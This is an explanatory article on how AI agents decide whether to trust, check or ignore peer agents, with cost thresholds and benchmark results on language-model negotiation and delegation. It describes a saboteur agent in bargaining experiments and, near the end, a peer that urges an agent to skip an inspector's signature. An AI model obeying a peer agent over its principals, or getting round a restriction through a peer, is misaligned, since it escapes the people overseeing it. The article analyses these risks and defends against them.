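The agent that cast the second rejection had usually identified the saboteur. But it rarely noted in its private reasoning (0.8% of cases) that the saboteur's vote made its own decisive. Some agents concluded the opposite, that the deal would fail whatever they did.

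Suppose a hard bargainer is offered a deal worth 77 points to it, ending without a deal is worth 67, and it hopes for a later deal worth 92. Holding out is better than accepting only if the chance of getting the later deal is above (77 − 67) / (92 − 67) = 40%. If the bargainer expects the saboteur to reject everything, it should lower its estimate of that chance, because the later deal would need the votes of all the other honest agents. An agent that has only a trust score of 0.3 for the saboteur would still have to work this out.

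The scores did change how agents judged proposals. Agents were more likely to reject an acceptable deal if they distrusted the proposer, which often meant turning down a good offer from the saboteur. The instructions made Grok more willing to settle with proposers it trusted, and it more often gave as its reason that the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini formed the more accurate scores with its own criteria but benefited less. When Gemini cast the deciding rejection, it had ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

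The failure may be specific to how some models bargain. Sarker and colleagues left DeepSeek-V4-Flash out of the main comparison because it had little room to improve. Without any trust scores, it reached agreement in 94.5% of games and almost never accepted a deal worse than no deal. They also tested only one saboteur at a time and did not train the agents to use trust. A designer using models like Grok or Gemini could have ordinary code work out which votes a deal still needs and tell each agent when its vote is likely to be decisive.

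## Choosing between trusting, checking and ignoring a peer

How reliable a peer has to be before an agent should act on its report depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose peer B's report 26 says that a spare machine part is sound. The agent can do one of three things:

- Accept the report and fit the part. This costs nothing if the part is sound. If it is cracked, the machine breaks down, which costs 10.
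- Ignore the report and make a new part, which costs 3.
- Check the part with a test that is always right. The test costs 1, and if the part is cracked the agent still has to make a new one for 3.

### Two thresholds

If p is the probability that the report is right, the expected costs are:

- Accept: 10(1 − p)
- Check: 1 + 3(1 − p)
- Ignore: 3

Accepting is better than checking when 7(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above 6/7 (about 0.86). Checking is better than ignoring when 3(1 − p) is less than 2, so when p is above 1/3. The agent should therefore accept the report when p is above 6/7, check it when p is between 1/3 and 6/7, and ignore it when p is below 1/3.

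For other costs, let D be the damage from a false report, W the cost of doing the work alone and c the cost of the check. The agent should accept the report if the probability that it is true is above 1 − c/(D − W), and ignore it if that probability is below c/W. If a breakdown cost 100 instead of 10, the upper threshold would rise to 0.99. The lower one would stay at 1/3, because an agent that checks or ignores the report never risks a breakdown. If the check cost 2.1, the two thresholds would meet at 0.7. If it cost more, the agent should never check, and should accept the report above 0.7 and ignore it below.

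### Four answers for report 26

Four ways of estimating B's reliability from its first 25 reports give four different probabilities that report 26 is right. The table shows the expected cost of each action, calculated from the unrounded probabilities:

| Estimate | p | Accept | Check | Ignore | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 3.00 | accept |
| Beta score | 0.74 | 2.59 | 1.78 | 3.00 | check |
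| Beta score with forgetting (factor 0.8) | 0.46 | 5.43 | 2.63 | 3.00 | check |
| Switching model | 0.32 | 6.82 | 3.04 | 3.00 | ignore |

(All four treat B's accuracy as the probability that this particular report is right. If the agent also knew that nearly all spare parts are sound, it would have to combine that with the report.)

The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how B's reliability changes. Fixed types and the Beta score both treat it as constant. Fixed types allow only two levels, 90% and 30%, and B's record fits the higher one better. The Beta score allows any level and ends up close to B's average. With forgetting, the agent treats the last few reports as the best guide. The switching model allows for a lasting breakdown.

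Checking the report would cost only 0.04 more than ignoring it, and the case for ignoring it depends on details of the switching model that the agent can't confirm from the record. If a broken peer has a 10% chance of repair before each report, the probability that report 26 is right rises from 0.32 to 0.40, and the agent should check. If a broken peer were right 40% of the time instead of 30%, p could never fall below 0.4, so at these costs the agent would never have a reason to ignore B.

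There is even less reason to accept it, because a peer that had been sound throughout would be very unlikely to make the run of errors B has made recently.

An agent that cannot decide among the four estimates can compare each action's loss with that of the best action under the same estimate. Checking never loses more than 0.30 extra. Ignoring the report can lose 2.00 extra, and accepting it 3.82. So the agent should check report 26, even though another action has a lower loss on two of the four estimates.

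### What a check is worth

The *value of information* of a check is the expected saving it brings because its result may change the decision. It is the expected cost of the best action without the check, minus the expected cost if the agent could have the result for nothing. In this example it is the smaller of two amounts:

7(1 − p) and 3p

An agent that would otherwise accept the report saves 7 whenever the check shows the report is false, because it pays 3 for a new part instead of 10 for a breakdown. An agent that would otherwise ignore the report saves 3 whenever the check shows it is right. For report 26, the value of the check is 0.70 with fixed types, 1.81 with the Beta score, 1.37 with forgetting and 0.96 with the switching model. The check costs 1, so it is worth buying only with the Beta score or with forgetting.

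The value of checking is highest at p = 0.7, where the agent would be indifferent between accepting and ignoring. It falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the agent is already certain and no result can change its belief.

A check can also be worthless even when the agent is far from certain and would learn something from the result. Suppose a mistake with the machine would be unacceptable, and the agent has already decided to make a new part whatever B reports. The agent could test the old part to learn whether B was right, but the test would not help with this decision.

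Or suppose the agent can send B a test part whose condition the agent already knows. With fixed types, the odds that B is sound are about 9,900 to 1. A wrong answer would divide them by 7, to about 1,400 to 1, and report 26 would still have a 90% chance of being right. The agent would accept the report after either answer, so the test is worth nothing. With the switching model, a right answer would raise p from 0.32 to 0.35, just enough for the agent to check the report instead of ignoring it. That change would save 0.06, and B has only a 32% chance of giving the right answer, so the test is worth about 0.02.

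The calculations above assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check never rejects a sound part but misses one cracked part in five. Checking then costs 1 + 4.4(1 − p) on average and is the best choice only when p is between 0.55 and 0.82, rather than between 0.33 and 0.86. An agent that estimates B's reliability at 0.46 should now ignore the report. A second language model may well be a check of this kind, since models often make the same mistakes.

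### Learning by handing over work

If the agent will deal with the peer again, its choice now also affects what it will know about the peer later. It usually finds out how well the peer did a job it delegated, but it learns nothing about the peer by doing the job itself.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) works through an example with three jobs. The first and third are type X, and the second is type Y. For each job, the agent can either delegate to a partner at no charge and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. A failure costs 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5.

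For each type of job, X and Y, the partner is good with probability 0.7 and otherwise weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X. If it does, the partner is equally likely to be good or weak at X. The partner's performance on Y gives no information about its ability at X.

On the first job, the partner succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The agent's best choice for the third job depends on the result:

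- After a success, the probability that the partner is good at X rises to 0.875, and the possible update brings it down to 0.725. The partner will then succeed at the third job with probability 0.735, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. This is less than the 3.5 for the backup.
- After a failure, the probability that the partner is good at X falls to 0.25, and the possible update brings it up to 0.35. Delegating would cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup.
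- If the agent used the backup on the first job, it has no result to go on. Delegating would cost 3.94, so it should use the backup again.

| First job | Expected cost, job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 6.63 |
| Backup | 1.80 | 2.24 | 3.50 | 7.54 |

Delegating the first job saves 0.68 immediately and another 0.23 on the third job, because the agent knows more by then. Delegating the first job would therefore be right even if it cost slightly more than using the backup.

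The same effect can keep B from being ignored permanently. With the switching model, an agent that ignores report 26 gains no evidence about B, so it will have no reason to treat report 27 or any later report differently. Ignoring them may be right, but if B is sound, the agent will never find out.

Now suppose that B is going to send reports 27 and 28 as well, with the same costs. Checking report 26 costs 0.045 more than ignoring it. If the report turns out to be right, which has a 32% chance, the probability that report 27 is right rises to 0.35, and checking that one saves 0.05 compared with ignoring it. If report 27 is also right, the probability for report 28 is 0.43, and checking it saves 0.29. The expected later savings are

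0.318 × (0.053 + 0.351 × 0.285) ≈ 0.049,

which is slightly more than 0.045. So the agent should ignore report 26 if it is the last or the last but one, and check it if at least two more will follow. The longer the two will work together, the stronger the case for checking.

### How well language models make these choices

Chu and Huang built a benchmark of 324 such scenarios, covering 23 kinds of joint work, from handling conflicting advice to choosing contracts. In each one a language model makes three decisions in a row. The prompt states the costs and how the partner behaves, so it is possible to calculate the best choice exactly at every point, including after an earlier mistake. Chu and Huang tested seven models, running each scenario once per model. The table shows how often all three decisions were optimal, along with two narrower results:

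| Model | All three decisions optimal | Bought a test when none was worthwhile (of 32) | Paid more at first in order to learn, when that was best (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

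The scores of DeepSeek and Qwen are somewhat misleading, because a reply that the scoring program couldn't read counted as a mistake and ended the scenario. This left 82 of DeepSeek's 972 decisions and 98 of Qwen's unreached. DeepSeek came second when measured by how far its choices fell short of the best available action, as a share of the gap between the best and worst actions. Its average shortfall was 1.2%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.7% for Gemini.

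The tests in the third column come from 74 scenarios in which the work depended on two contributors. The model could pay to test either one before starting, and had information that one of them might be replaced later. In 32 of these scenarios, no test was worth its price, but six of the seven models still bought tests, 108 in total. All but one of these were of the contributor that would stay, which is the more sensible one to test because the result remains valid. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by only 0.046. Of the 108 tests, 61 would have had no benefit even if they were free.

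As well as over-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the test in eight of the other 42 scenarios, where testing was the best choice.

The last column covers scenarios in which the first step with the lowest immediate cost was not the best one. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 in the first round, compared with 1.860 for following one adviser. But reserving both shows only that at least one route worked, not which adviser to rely on next time. Over all three rounds, the cost is 9.28 for reserving both and 8.68 for following one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reserved both.

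Sonnet had trouble with this way of learning, not with paying for information in general. Seven of these scenarios had a twin with the same partner and payoffs, in which Sonnet could learn about the partner by buying an audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven twins but made the wrong first choice in all seven originals. A designer who counted only how often Sonnet checks its partners would have missed this, and might even have thought Sonnet too trusting in one set of scenarios and too suspicious in another.

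Models can adjust to evidence about a partner and still buy more protection than it justifies. In another test, Chu and Huang gave each model pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or in how the partner worked. In one pair, the cheapest choice was to keep the ordinary contract after the partner passed a quality check and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a fail.

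Chu and Huang found that giving models the exact probabilities for a partner's hidden condition helped only a little. They tested this on 24 scenarios, comparing decisions made after the same history. With the probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones in 59 decisions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five new ones in 50. Qwen corrected eight and made no new ones, but six of those corrections only replaced replies that weren't valid actions. Sarker and colleagues similarly found that negotiating agents with accurate trust scores often failed to use them.

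In all these scenarios, the prompt told the models how the partner worked, including how often a good partner succeeds and how likely its condition is to change. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model decides when it knows how its partner works, not how well it would cope with an opaque peer such as B, where the hard part is choosing a row in the table of estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score is good evidence that it could make the right choice once it had the right row. The scenarios are also invented and only three decisions long, and with one run of each, the differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna may be partly chance.

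### What each response needs and costs

An agent doesn't have to rely on a single response to a doubtful peer, because the responses have different requirements:

| Response | What the agent needs | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | 3f + 1 agents if messages are unsigned, and a limit f that holds | Extra agents, rounds and messages | More than f agents are faulty, or correct agents share an error |
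| Filter | Comparable reports from enough neighbours, at most F of them faulty | Extra links, and the loss of unusual reports | The unusual report is the right one |
| Discount | Past reports with known outcomes, or related statements to compare | Finding out the outcomes, or asking extra questions | The peer changes, or builds up a record in order to exploit it |
| Infer | A list of types with at least one close to the truth | Modelling and computation | The true type is missing, or two types predict the same behaviour |
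| Check | A test that doesn't share the peer's errors | A fee for each report | The test misses the error |

Inference and discounting by track record both produce a probability that a peer's next report is right, which the agent can compare with the thresholds. Tolerating and filtering don't need this probability, so they suit an agent that has many peers and knows little about each.

Checking works whether or not a peer still behaves as it used to. An agent that stops checking a trusted peer saves the checking fee, but its score for that peer goes out of date unless the agent learns in some other way which reports were wrong.

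### When a peer gives instructions

The thresholds apply to claims, which are either true or false, but a peer's message can also contain a request. Suppose a peer with an excellent record reports that the part is sound and asks the agent to fit it without waiting for the inspector's signature. The agent may have good reason to believe the report, but a record of accuracy doesn't authorize the peer to waive the signature.

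*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, names three "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance when it decides how to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the core of its own document, the Model Spec, is a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the parties whose intentions count are users, developers and OpenAI. Neither list includes other agents as a separate group, which suggests that a peer has no authority merely because it is a peer.

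OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially unchanged. But the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, which would presumably cover a peer that tries to talk an agent into something. Under a new note, the model also must not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that is not allowed to fit the part without a signature therefore must not ask B to fit it either.

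These documents describe what the developers want. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, so an agent shouldn't count on a peer to follow it.
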